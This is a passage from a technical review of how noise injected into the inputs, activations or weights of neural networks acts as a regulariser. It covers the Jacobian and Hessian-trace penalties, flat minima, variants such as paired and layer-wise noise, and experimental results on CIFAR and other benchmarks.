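Camuto and colleagues extended the analysis to networks with additive noise on the input and on every hidden layer. Their derivation combines the two calculations above. Write $h_L$ for the output scores, and $\varepsilon_k$ for the noise on layer k, with noise level $\sigma_k$. The Jacobian $J_k$ is the matrix of first derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activations of layer k:

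$$(J_k)_{ij} = \frac{\partial h_{L,i}}{\partial h_{k,j}}.$$

To first order, noise $\varepsilon_k$ in layer k shifts the scores by $J_k\varepsilon_k$, and the shifts from different layers add up to

$$\mathcal{E} \approx \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} J_k\,\varepsilon_k.$$

Now expand the loss around the clean scores. If g is the list of its first derivatives with respect to the scores, and H the matrix of its second derivatives, then

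$$\mathcal{L}(h_L + \mathcal{E}) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_L) + g^\top\mathcal{E} + \tfrac12\,\mathcal{E}^\top H\,\mathcal{E}.$$

Averaging over the noise removes the term with g, since every $\varepsilon_k$ has mean zero. In the last term, products of noise from different layers also average to zero because the draws are independent. Within one layer, the product of two noise entries averages to $\sigma_k^2$ if they are the same entry and to zero otherwise, so only the diagonal entries of $J_k^\top H J_k$ remain. Their sum is the trace, written Tr, and the penalty is

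$$R = \frac12\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(J_k^\top H J_k\big),$$

averaged over the examples in the batch.

Camuto and colleagues collect everything else in a remainder. Much of it involves higher powers of the noise level, but one part is of order $\sigma_k^2$, the same as R. This part multiplies g by the second derivatives of the network and corresponds to the term that Bishop dropped. According to *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), which trains a speech decoder on brain recordings with added artifact noise, this part vanishes if the network is nearly linear in the directions of the noise, or if g is close to zero because the predictions already match the labels. The approximation should therefore improve as training converges. The same analysis shows that when the noise is not equally strong in all directions, the penalty falls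 mainly on the network's sensitivity in the directions where the noise varies most.

For the squared loss, H is the identity matrix and

$$R = \frac12\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\sigma_k^2\,\lVert J_k\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert J_k\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. With noise on the last hidden layer only, the Jacobian is the output weight matrix and the formula reduces to the ridge penalty from the start of this section.

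For cross-entropy, H depends on the predicted probabilities p. Its diagonal entries are $p_i(1-p_i)$ and its other entries are $-p_ip_j$. Multiplying out the trace gives

$$\mathrm{Tr}\big(J_k^\top H J_k\big) = \sum_j \Big[\sum_i p_i (J_k)_{ij}^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i (J_k)_{ij}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The bracket is the variance, across classes, of activation j's effect on the scores, with each class weighted by its probability. An activation that raises every score equally adds nothing to the penalty because it doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

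In their experiments, Camuto and colleagues use a simpler version that keeps only the diagonal of H:

$$R \approx \frac12\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\sigma_k^2\sum_{i,j} p_i(1-p_i)\,(J_k)_{ij}^2.$$

The dropped terms were negligible in measurements on small networks, which is the justification for dropping them. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 when $p_i$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p_i$ is 0.99, so the penalty comes mostly from examples whose predicted probabilities are not close to 0 or 1.

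### Smooth functions and late layers

A penalty on squared derivatives favors functions that change slowly. The wave sin(ωx) has slope ω cos(ωx), so its average squared slope grows with the square of ω. A wave of frequency 50 is penalized 100 times as much as one of frequency 5 with the same height. Camuto and colleagues prove a general version of this for functions that a neural network can represent. They use the Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves, to write the average squared derivative as an integral over all frequencies that gives high frequencies more weight. The formula also depends on the distribution of the data, because the penalty acts on the slope at the training inputs and doesn't directly constrain the function far from them.

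The penalty also falls more heavily on layers near the output. Noise in any layer must pass through all the layers after it, so the last layer's weights affect every term in R, while the first layer's weights affect only the term for input noise. Take a chain of three layers with one neuron each and weights a, b and c, which computes cba·x. With the squared loss and the same σ everywhere,

$$R = \tfrac12\sigma^2\big(c^2 + c^2b^2 + c^2b^2a^2\big).$$

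If all three weights are 1, the bracket equals 3. Halving c reduces it to 0.75, halving b to 1.5, and halving a to 2.25.

Camuto and colleagues conclude that each layer in a network trained with noise should compute a smoother function than the layer before it. They tested this on ReLU networks with six layers of 256 neurons. In networks trained with noise, the size of the weight matrices (with the weights of inactive neurons set to zero) decreased toward the output, as predicted. Networks trained without noise showed no such ordering.

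But part of this pattern could come from rescaling the weights between layers, which can leave the function unchanged. In the three-neuron chain, weights of a = 4, b = ½ and c = ½ compute the same function as three weights of 1, yet the bracket falls from 3 to about 1.31. Only the last term, which comes from the input noise, depends on the function alone. Shrinking weights in late layers are therefore weak evidence that the network as a whole is smoother.

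### Testing the penalty

Camuto and colleagues first compared R with the remainder directly, in networks with six layers of 256 neurons. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, and a table of Boston house prices, with noise variances of 0.1, 0.25, 1 and 4 (noise levels from about 0.32 to 2). They estimated the remainder by averaging the noisy loss over 1,000 draws and subtracting the clean loss and R. Across 250 random initializations, R was larger than the remainder for every batch and every variance. In a separate run of 10 networks, R stayed larger for the first 100 training steps.

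That supports treating R as the main effect early in training, though a remainder smaller than R can still be a large fraction of it. The test also covers only barely trained networks. An untrained classifier gives similar probabilities to all classes, which keeps $p_i(1-p_i)$ well away from zero. Training can make the classifier very confident, which pushes these terms toward zero, and a quadratic approximation may then be very inaccurate.

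Suppose there are two classes and the correct one scores 10 points higher, so the clean loss is almost zero. If the accumulated noise in that lead has a standard deviation of 10, the lead turns negative in 16% of draws, and the average loss is about 0.87. The penalty formula gives 0.002 because the loss is nearly flat around a lead of 10. Convergence makes the term with g vanish, but it does not prevent this kind of error.

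The second test was to train networks with R added to the loss and no noise. At a variance of 0.1, the test loss throughout training was nearly the same with R as with noise, and clearly different from that of networks with neither. This held for fully connected and convolutional classifiers on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, and for a regression network on the house prices. The curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, discussed in the next section, was also nearly the same in the two cases throughout training. The simplified penalty therefore reproduces most of the effect of noise at that level on these small networks.

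For the Fourier result, Camuto and colleagues trained six-layer ReLU networks to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. Averaged over 10 runs, networks trained with noise of variance 0.1 learned functions with weaker high-frequency components than networks trained without noise. They interpreted this as less overfitting. But the target itself contained frequencies up to 50, so suppressing high frequencies also removes some of the signal. The experiment confirms that the noise favors smoother functions, but whether that improves predictions depends on whether the true function is smooth.

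They also looked at the effects on classifiers. A classifier's margin at an input x is the distance that x must move before the prediction changes. If $h_A$ is the score of the correct class and $h_B$ the next highest, then to first order the margin is at least

$$\frac{h_A - h_B}{\sqrt2\,\lVert J_0\rVert_F}.$$

A smaller input Jacobian therefore guarantees a larger margin if the lead in the scores stays the same. In two-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, noise in all layers shrank $J_0$ more than noise on the input alone. When Camuto and colleagues corrupted the test images with noise, accuracy fell most slowly in the networks trained with noise in all layers or with R.

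Calibration improved as well. A classifier is well calibrated if the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. Expected calibration error, the usual measure, groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the groups. On both image sets, it was lower for networks trained with noise than for those trained without, and training with R reproduced some of the improvement. Camuto and colleagues caution that better calibration does not imply a lower error rate. A classifier that guesses at random and reports correspondingly low confidence is almost perfectly calibrated.

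### What averaging removes

R describes the noise's average effect on the loss, but an ordinary training step uses a single draw. The difference between one draw's effect and the average has mean zero, but its gradient still moves the weights at every step. In *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021) call this difference the implicit effect of the noise. They call the sum of R and the remainder the explicit effect.

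The implicit effect adds noise to the gradient, and that noise is not Gaussian even though the injected noise is. By the chain rule, the gradient for a weight is the activation that feeds into it multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron it leads to. Injected noise disturbs both factors, and a product of two noisy quantities has heavy tails, meaning it takes extreme values more often than a Gaussian variable does. Camuto, Wang and colleagues prove upper limits on how heavy these tails can get. For additive noise, the limits allow tails that fall off exponentially, which is slower than a Gaussian's. For multiplicative noise, they allow even heavier tails, especially in layers near the output.

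In an untrained network with four layers of 256 neurons, the measured gradient noise was both heavy-tailed and skewed (lopsided around its average). Removing the nonlinear activation functions eliminated the skew but not the heavy tails. The skew therefore comes from activation functions that treat positive and negative inputs differently, as the ReLU does.

To test whether this matters, Camuto, Wang and colleagues averaged the loss over M noise draws at each step. M = 1 is ordinary training with noise, and a large M removes most of the implicit effect while leaving the explicit one. On the sine-wave task, they computed each gradient on the whole data set so that batches added no randomness, and reached a lower training loss with M = 16 than with M = 1. They then added artificial noise to the gradients of the M = 16 networks. When they drew it from a heavy-tailed, skewed distribution fitted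 to the gradient noise at M = 1, training followed the same path as at M = 1. With fitted Gaussian noise, the networks did better than at M = 1. This is good evidence that the shape of the gradient noise causes the damage, at least to the training loss in this small task.

The fitted distribution is from the α-stable family, whose members all have infinite variance except the Gaussian. Camuto, Wang and colleagues prove limits that keep the variance of the gradient noise from additive injection finite, so the family is only a convenient approximation to the tails of that noise.

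It also gives a possible reason for the harm. Under symmetric Gaussian noise, gradient descent spends most of its time near the minima of the loss. Under heavy-tailed, skewed noise, the region where it spends most of its time can shift away from the minima. In a simulation with one weight and a loss with two minima, the shift was small when the tails were close to Gaussian and drastic when they were much heavier and skewed. For the general case, Camuto, Wang and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the bias, so a large shift is possible but hasn't been shown to occur in real networks. Heavy tails also help training jump out of narrow minima into wider ones, which could be an advantage.

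On SVHN and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks trained with R consistently had a lower test loss than those trained with additive noise of variance 0.1. The 2020 paper had described the two test losses as nearly identical, so the difference is probably modest at this noise level. With multiplicative noise on SVHN, larger values of M began to give a lower test loss than smaller ones as the variance rose, and the gradient noise became more heavy-tailed and skewed. That fits Leblanc and colleagues' finding that, for weak noise in the weights, extra draws per step barely improved the final test loss. These comparisons all use the cross-entropy loss, so they don't show how much of the harm would appear in the error rate.

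## What does noise in the weights penalize?

Transient weight noise computes each gradient at w + Z instead of at w. The average of these gradients over the draws of Z is the gradient of a different function,

$$L_\sigma(w) = \mathbb{E}_Z\big[L(w+Z)\big],$$

where L is the training loss. The value of $L_\sigma$ at w is a weighted average of L over the points around w. Leblanc and colleagues point out that this is a convolution, the operation that blurs a photograph. Training with transient weight noise is therefore stochastic gradient descent on a blurred copy of the training loss. A pit much narrower than σ nearly disappears in the copy, while a basin much wider than σ hardly changes.

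A Taylor expansion shows what the blur adds when σ is small:

$$L(w+Z) \approx L(w) + Z\cdot\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\, Z^\top \nabla^2 L(w)\, Z.$$

Here ∇²L is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Averaging over Z works as it did for activation noise. The term with ∇L vanishes, and only the diagonal of the Hessian remains in the last term:

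$$L_\sigma(w) \approx L(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2 L(w)\big).$$

The Hessian trace is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. For a smooth loss, the third-order terms cancel by symmetry and the error is of order σ⁴.

Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, tested the approximation on networks they had fine-tuned (trained further on a new task after training on other data). They added Gaussian noise to the finished weights and averaged the rise in training loss over 100 draws. The average rise was within 3% of ½σ² times the Hessian trace.

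### Flat and sharp minima

The smallest example has two weights in a chain, an input of 1 and a target of 1, so the loss is

$$f(w_1,w_2) = \tfrac12 (w_1w_2-1)^2.$$

Consider a model with output w₁w₂ and loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair of weights whose product is 1 has zero loss. The second derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are w₂² and w₁², so averaging the loss over Gaussian weight noise with standard deviation σ adds about ½σ²(w₁² + w₂²). At σ = 0.1, this is about 0.01 at the minimum (1, 1) and about 0.5 at the minimum (10, 0.1). The second value is larger because the output there is more sensitive to w₂. Adding 0.1 to w₂ moves the output from 1 to 1.1 at (1, 1), but from 1 to 2 at (10, 0.1). Without noise, gradient descent stays at whichever minimum it reaches, but with noise the loss is lower at (1, 1).

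The point (1, 1) is a flat minimum of the training loss, meaning that the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, while (10, 0.1) is a sharp minimum. In the 1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber observed that the weights at a flat minimum need to be specified only to low precision, and conjectured that such minima have a small generalization gap. The Hessian trace measures the average curvature over all directions, so the loss at a minimum with a small trace can still curve sharply in a few of them.

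Both minima in the example compute the same function, so they have the same train–test gap, even though one has 50 times the Hessian trace of the other. This is a simple case of an objection Dinh and colleagues raised in 2017, that flatness depends on how the network is parameterized.

### Curvature of the loss and curvature of the network

Write $s_i$ for the network's i-th output score. As before, g is the list of first derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores and H the matrix of second derivatives. J is now the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the weights. Differentiating the loss twice gives

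$$\nabla^2 L = J^\top H J + \sum_i g_i\,\nabla^2 s_i,$$

averaged over the training examples. The first part comes from the curvature of the loss function. The second comes from the curvature of the network itself, and each score's contribution is proportional to how much the loss still wants that score to change.

The first part leads to the penalty ½σ² Tr(JᵀHJ), which has the same form as the penalty for activation noise. The two penalties are closely related because noise of level σ in a layer's weights acts like noise of level σ‖x‖ on its outputs, where x is the layer's input. With the squared loss, each layer therefore contributes ½σ²‖x‖² times the squared sensitivity of the scores to that layer's outputs. Weight noise thus discourages layers from having both large inputs and outputs to which the scores are highly sensitive.

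The second part can be positive or negative. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues prove in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2023) that it drops out in two cases as σ goes to zero.

In some networks, the scores have no curvature in any single weight. For example, the product w₁w₂ is linear in each weight when the other is fixed. Linear networks have this property, and so do ReLU networks as long as the noise does not push any neuron across the kink at zero. For these networks, the first part accounts for the whole effect of the blur, up to an error of order σ³.

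The other case is a network flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss exactly. Near such a fit, g is close to zero, and so is the second part. The theorem requires a loss like the squared loss, which has a single best prediction. It doesn't cover cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows and so has no minimum at finite weights. For two classes the network can separate perfectly, Orvieto and colleagues conjecture that the weights grow forever in the direction with the smallest ‖J‖²_F among those that classify every example with a given margin. Their experiments agree with this.

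The exception for ReLU networks covers fewer cases than it appears to. If a neuron's inputs over the training set are spread evenly around zero, noise in its weights pushes some of them across the kink. This raises the neuron's average output by an amount proportional to σ², the same order as the penalty. Batch normalization, which many image classifiers use, divides each activation by its spread over the batch, which makes the scores curved in single weights whatever the activation function.

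Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, tested whether the second part matters in practice. They trained image classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in three ways: with weight noise, with an explicit penalty on the full Hessian trace, and with a penalty on the first part alone. The last of these raised accuracy by 1.6 points on ImageNet, while the other two barely helped. The explicit trace penalty has none of the noise's higher-order effects, so those effects probably aren't what spoils weight noise. That leaves the second part as the likely culprit. (Their formula for the penalty lacks the factor ½, so a given σ² may mean a penalty twice as strong as the noise's, but this only stretches the scale on which they compare the methods.)

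The second part depends on how the Jacobian changes as the weights move. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian changes mostly where neurons switch on or off, so the second part reflects the benefit of switching to a different set of active neurons. Dauphin and colleagues argue that learning needs this information and that a penalty on the second part suppresses it. A simpler possible explanation is that, because the second part can be negative, training reduces the total penalty by making that part more negative, without making the network any less sensitive to its weights. The experiment by Dauphin and colleagues does not separate the two explanations.

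### When the penalty is a familiar one

In a few simple models, the penalty turns out to be one that statisticians already use. Give the two-weight chain a general target y. Its blurred loss is, exactly,

$$\tfrac12(w_1w_2-y)^2 + \tfrac12\sigma^2(w_1^2+w_2^2) + \tfrac12\sigma^4.$$

The prediction is the product p = w₁w₂. Among all pairs of weights with that product, the smallest value of w₁² + w₂² is 2|p|. Training therefore minimizes ½(p − y)² + σ²|p|, ignoring the constant. With σ = 0.1, a target of 1 gives a prediction of 0.99, and any target between −0.01 and 0.01 gives a prediction of exactly zero.

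This is the Lasso for a single coefficient. The Lasso is a form of linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and it sets many small coefficients to exactly zero. Orvieto and colleagues derive the full version from a diagonal network, a linear model that writes each coefficient as a difference of two squares, β_j = a_j² − b_j². The blur adds

$$2\sigma^2\sum_j c_j\,(a_j^2+b_j^2),$$

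where c_j is the average squared value of input feature j. The cheapest way to produce a given β_j is to set one of the two weights to zero, and the penalty becomes 2σ² Σ c_j|β_j|. Earlier work found a similar preference for sparse solutions in these networks, but only when training started from very small weights. Orvieto and colleagues don't recommend noise as a way of solving the Lasso, for which faster algorithms exist.

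For a linear network with one hidden layer, whose output is W₂W₁x, the result is a penalty on the nuclear norm. The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches its principal directions. Let X hold the n inputs as rows, let d₂ be the number of outputs, and write A = W₂W₁. The blur adds

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}\Big[d_2\lVert W_1X^\top\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\,\lVert X\rVert_F^2\Big],$$

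and for a given A the smallest value of this is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sqrt{d_2}\,\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert AX^\top\rVert_*,$$

where the star marks the nuclear norm. Just as the Lasso favors few nonzero coefficients, this penalty favors few nonzero singular values, so the network's predictions vary along only a few directions. In both models, the noise puts a penalty on squared weights, as weight decay does. The absolute values appear only because the model multiplies weights together.

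### Very wide networks

The constant ½σ⁴ in the two-weight chain looks harmless, but it grows with the width of the network. Perturbing both layers of the linear network gives

$$(W_2+Z_2)(W_1+Z_1)x = W_2W_1x + (W_2Z_1+Z_2W_1)x + Z_2Z_1x.$$

The middle terms produce the nuclear-norm penalty. The last term, noise multiplied by noise, adds

$$\frac{\sigma^4}{2n}\,d_1d_2\,\lVert X\rVert_F^2$$

to the average loss, where d₁ is the number of hidden neurons. Suppose the inputs have length 1, there is one output, and W₂ and W₁x also have length 1. At σ = 0.1, the useful penalty is then 0.01. With 1,000 hidden neurons, the extra term is 0.05, and with 100,000 it is 5. The noise has simply swamped the weights. A list of 1,000 weights with total length 1 has typical entries of about 0.03, a third of the size of the noise.

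In a linear network with the squared loss, the extra term doesn't depend on the weights, so it doesn't affect the average gradient. The harm comes from the individual draws. With 1,000 hidden neurons, the last term shifts the output by a random amount with standard deviation 0.32 at every step, so each gradient includes a correction for an error unrelated to the data. Orvieto and colleagues show that the same explosion occurs in ReLU networks as the width goes to infinity.

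Their remedy is to add noise to only one of the M layers at each step, chosen at random, at level σ√M. Each layer receives noise of variance Mσ² in one step out of M on average, so its average variance is still σ² and the penalty of order σ² is unchanged. But two layers never have noise in the same step, so products such as Z₂Z₁ cannot arise. The drawback is that the chosen layer gets stronger noise, which in a ReLU network pushes more neurons across the kink.

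Orvieto and colleagues first compared noise in all weights with noise in one random layer on a small linear network with synthetic data. Both minimized the regularized loss with 50 hidden neurons, but only the layer-wise noise came close with 300. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 or 5,000 neurons, layer-wise noise also gave the lowest Hessian trace and the best test accuracy. On a standard image classifier with 11 million weights, noise in all the weights at once made the Hessian trace rise sharply at σ = 0.1, although the noise is meant to lower it.

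### Averaging the gradients at w + Z and w − Z

A second problem affects networks of any width. The gradient at the perturbed weights is approximately

$$\nabla L(w+Z) \approx \nabla L(w) + \nabla^2L(w)\,Z + \tfrac12\nabla\big(Z^\top\nabla^2L(w)\,Z\big).$$

The last term produces the penalty and is of order σ². The middle term averages to zero over many draws, but in a single draw it is of order σ, which is much larger when σ is small. An ordinary noisy step is therefore mostly random motion, with a slight bias toward flatter regions.

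Zhang and colleagues remove the middle term by computing two gradients per step, one at w + Z and one at w − Z, and moving along their average:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{2}\big[\nabla L(w+Z)+\nabla L(w-Z)\big].$$

Reversing the sign of Z reverses the middle term and leaves the last one unchanged, so averaging over Z and −Z cancels the larger disturbance and keeps the penalty. This takes twice the computation of an ordinary step. The method can also use several pairs per step, with a corresponding increase in computation.

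The two-weight chain with target 1 shows the size of the effect when the weights start at the sharp minimum (10, 0.1) and the noise draw is Z = (0.1, 0.1).

| Where the gradient is taken | Gradient for w₁ | Gradient for w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w + Z = (10.1, 0.2) | 0.204 | 10.302 |
| w − Z = (9.9, 0) | 0 | −9.9 |
| Average of the two | 0.102 | 0.201 |
| Blurred loss at σ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

A single noisy gradient pushes w₂ about 50 times as hard as w₁, although the blurred loss has almost no slope in w₂. The paired gradient is nearly right for w₁, the weight that must shrink to reach the flatter minimum. Its remaining error in w₂ averages out over more noise draws.

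Both methods minimize the same blurred loss on average, so any difference between them must come from the randomness of the steps. Zhang and colleagues compared the paired step with two independent draws, which take the same amount of computation, and found higher test accuracy with the pair. The final Hessian trace was also 10.6% smaller on average with pairs than with unpaired noise.

Pairing does not solve the width problem, because averaging does not cancel the product Z₂Z₁, which stays the same when both matrices change sign. Perturbing one layer at a time removes this product but leaves the first-order term, which pairing cancels. The two methods could therefore be combined.

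The success of the paired step seems to conflict with the result of Dauphin and colleagues, whose explicit penalty on the Hessian trace also has no first-order term but hardly helped. The training settings may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues mostly fine-tuned networks that ended up fitting nearly all of their training examples, so g and the curvature of the network were probably both small. Dauphin and colleagues trained from scratch, where g is large for much of training. However, Zhang and colleagues also report gains when training from scratch on pairs of images and captions, so the settings can explain at most part of the difference.

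### Anticorrelated noise and the path along the minima

Adding transient noise to the weights is equivalent to adding persistent noise and subtracting it one step later. The disturbance at one step is then ξ_{t+1} − ξ_t, and the previous one is ξ_t − ξ_{t−1}. Because ξ_t appears in both with opposite signs, their correlation is −½, which is why Orvieto and colleagues (2022) called the noise anticorrelated. The disturbances add up to ξ_t − ξ_0, which has a standard deviation of σ√2 however long training lasts. At σ = 0.001, that is 0.0014 after 10,000 steps, compared with 0.1 for independent noise.

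On average, the weights without their latest noise, w_t − ξ_t, take gradient steps on L + ½σ² Tr(∇²L). The 2022 paper proves that the gradient of this regularized loss becomes small, up to an error that shrinks as σ does. The proof assumes that each noise entry is σ or −σ with equal probability, rather than Gaussian.

A "widening valley" shows why taking the noise out again matters. Let v be a single weight and u a list of d weights, with loss

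$$L(u,v) = \tfrac12 v^2\lVert u\rVert^2.$$

Every point with v = 0 is a minimum, and the Hessian trace there is ‖u‖², so the minima get flatter as u approaches 0. Plain gradient descent stops at the first minimum it reaches.

With transient noise, the blurred loss is exactly ½(v² + σ²)(‖u‖² + dσ²). On the valley floor, its gradient with respect to u is σ²u, so each step multiplies u by 1 − ησ² on average, and the weights move toward the flattest point.

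Independent persistent noise has the opposite effect. Each step adds dσ² to ‖u‖² on average, and the gradient removes only about σ² when the learning rate is small, so if d is more than 1, the weights drift to ever sharper minima. The 2022 paper proves the same three outcomes for this valley: plain gradient descent gets stuck, gradient descent with independent noise diverges, and gradient descent with anticorrelated noise reaches the flattest minimum.

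Shalova and colleagues extend the analysis to general smooth losses with a set of zero-loss weights, in the limit of small learning rate and small noise. The weights first reach this set after on the order of 1/η steps. The loss gradient is then nearly zero, so the much weaker pull of the penalty drives the motion. If that pull moves the weights off the set, the loss gradient, which is stronger by a factor of about 1/σ², pushes them back, so only the part of the pull along the set has a lasting effect. The weights therefore move in directions that reduce ½Tr(∇²L) while the training loss stays at zero.

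In the widening valley with η = σ = 0.1, each step multiplies u by 0.999. After 1,000 steps, or 1/(ησ²), u has shrunk to 37% of its starting length. Most of the flattening can therefore happen long after the training loss has stopped falling, and a run that stops at zero training loss may miss it. The path ends where the trace cannot fall any further along the set, though there may be flatter minima elsewhere.

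Gaussian noise on the gradient makes the weights move at random along the zero-loss set, with a drift that depends on the logarithms of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues rather than on its trace. Random batch selection causes no movement at either of the time scales that Shalova and colleagues analyze, because at zero training loss every example's gradient is zero and the choice of batch makes no difference. In this limit, ordinary stochastic gradient descent stops at the first zero-loss point it reaches unless noise is added.

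### Matching the noise to the size of the weights

So far every weight has received noise of the same level, which is why the two-weight chain prefers (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). Multiplicative noise, with each weight w_j becoming w_j(1 + ε_j), removes that preference. Shalova and colleagues derive its penalty,

$$\tfrac12\sigma^2\sum_j w_j^2\,\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial w_j^2},$$

which in the chain is ½σ²(w₁²w₂² + w₂²w₁²) = σ²(w₁w₂)². At σ = 0.1, this equals 0.01 at both minima. The noise no longer distinguishes between weights that compute the same function.

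Scaling the noise by each individual weight has a drawback, which *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes for measurements of flatness. A weight of exactly zero gets no noise, so the minimum looks perfectly flat along the zero weights even if the network is very sensitive to them. The usual solution is to scale the noise by the size of a whole layer or a whole filter (the group of weights that produces one output channel in a convolutional network).

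*Incorruptible Neural Networks* trains with a version of this in which the largest weight in each filter sets that filter's noise level. Rescaling a filter doesn't make the noise relatively smaller, since the noise scales with it. The choice comes from analog computer chips, which store weights as electrical conductances in a limited range, so their errors are proportional to the largest weight. Strong noise made the gradients too small for training to make progress, but starting with weak noise and increasing it during training eased the problem. Zhang and colleagues, who used weaker noise of the same level in every weight, found no significant gain from increasing it gradually.

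Another option is to set each weight's noise according to its recent gradients. Leblanc and colleagues tried three such schemes, and the best lowered test error on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, by only 0.3 points compared with equal noise on every weight.

*Uniform Sampling from High-dimensional Spectral Norm Balls* (Metel, 2026) gives each weight matrix its own noise radius ρ, which limits the spectral norm (largest singular value) of the perturbation. A perturbation with spectral norm ρ changes the layer's output by at most ρ times the length of the layer's input. Sampling uniformly from all perturbations within the radius used to be impractical, and one software package warns of long waits when the smaller dimension of the matrix exceeds six.

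Metel proves that when the matrix is large, nearly all the singular values of such a draw are close to ρ. A program can then draw random directions, set every singular value to ρ, and skip the hard part of the calculation. This works for matrices as large as 5,120 × 25,600, the largest weight matrix in one language model with 32 billion weights. Gaussian noise on a matrix of that shape has singular values from about 88σ to 232σ, so it disturbs some directions more than twice as strongly as others. Metel's experiments test only the sampling method, so it remains open whether the more even noise trains better networks.

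## How do train and test error change as the noise grows?

In linear regression, input noise acts as an exact ridge penalty, so a short calculation gives both errors at every noise level. Take a model with d weights, n training examples, and labels that equal a linear function of the input plus a random error of variance 1. The true weights are β, and the input entries are uncorrelated, with an average square of 1. If noise-free training finds the weights b, minimizing the average loss under input noise gives

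$$w = \frac{b}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

Averaged over training sets, the mean squared errors on clean data are

$$\text{train} = 1 - \frac dn + \Big(\lVert\beta\rVert^2 + \frac dn\Big)\frac{\sigma^4}{(1+\sigma^2)^2}, \qquad \text{test} = 1 + \frac{\lVert\beta\rVert^2\sigma^4 + d/n}{(1+\sigma^2)^2},$$

and the gap between them is 2(d/n)/(1 + σ²). With ‖β‖ = 1 and four examples per weight, the numbers are:

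| σ | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.23 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.31 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 0.10 |

The gap shrinks with each increase in noise, but the test error falls only until σ = 0.5 and then climbs past its starting point. Weak noise barely raises the training error here, because that increase is proportional to σ⁴, while the drop in test error is proportional to σ². Very strong noise pushes the weights toward zero, and the gap closes because the model ignores its input and does equally badly on all data. The best noise level satisfies σ² = (d/n)/‖β‖², so with more data per weight, the best noise level is lower and reduces the test error less.

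### A small network on CIFAR-100

For deep networks, the evidence has to come from sweeps. Leblanc and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers on CIFAR-100, using transient weight noise and Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They compared a single noise draw shared by the whole batch with a separate draw for each example. These are the average test errors over five seeds:

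| σ | Shared draw | One draw per example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| 0.00125 | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.0025 | 68.3% | 68.0% |
| 0.005 | 67.0% | 66.2% |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 63.6% |
| 0.02 | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| 0.04 | 65.1% | 62.6% |
| 0.08 | 72.1% | 67.6% |

Both columns have the valley that linear regression predicts, nearly flat between σ = 0.02 and σ = 0.04 and rising steeply after that. The left side is less steep than the theory of weak noise suggests. If the benefit were proportional to σ², it would quadruple with each doubling of σ. With a separate noise draw for each example, it roughly doubled instead, with gains over noise-free training of 0.8, 1.9, 3.6 and 6.3 points at the first four levels. However, the penalty acts on the cross-entropy, and the error rate need not change in proportion.

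The two columns also show that noise does more than add a penalty. Both methods blur the training loss in nearly the same way on average (the per-example shortcut is not exact for convolutional layers), but a shared draw makes each gradient more random. At σ = 0.08, the network with shared draws was 2.2 points worse than the network without noise, while the one with separate draws was 2.3 points better. So much of the rise in error at high noise comes from the randomness of the steps, which a better estimate of the same gradient can reduce.

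Differences of half a point in this table are within ordinary variation, even between averages of five seeds. Leblanc and colleagues report 62.4% in one experiment and 61.9% in another for what appears to be the same setup, with one draw per example and the best noise level. The 7.4-point improvement at σ = 0.02 is much larger than this variation.

They give no training errors, so the size of the gap is unknown. Test error fell by 7.4 points, so the gap narrowed by at least that much unless the noise also lowered training error. That is possible, because a network that is wrong on 70% of test images may not have fitted its training set well either.

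### Stronger baselines leave less to gain

A noise-free error of 70% on CIFAR-100 is high. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, reached 20.7% on the same data. Weight noise did not improve its error on clean test images at any of six levels from 0.02 to 0.08, and the strongest noise raised the error to 23.0%.

The two experiments differ in several ways, so they don't isolate the cause. The ResNet-18 runs already used random cropping and flipping of the images, weight decay, and label smoothing, which replaces each correct label with a slightly less certain one. All of these discourage overfitting, so the noise may have had little overfitting left to reduce. The noise levels are also on different scales, since the ResNet-18 noise is relative to the largest weight in each filter.

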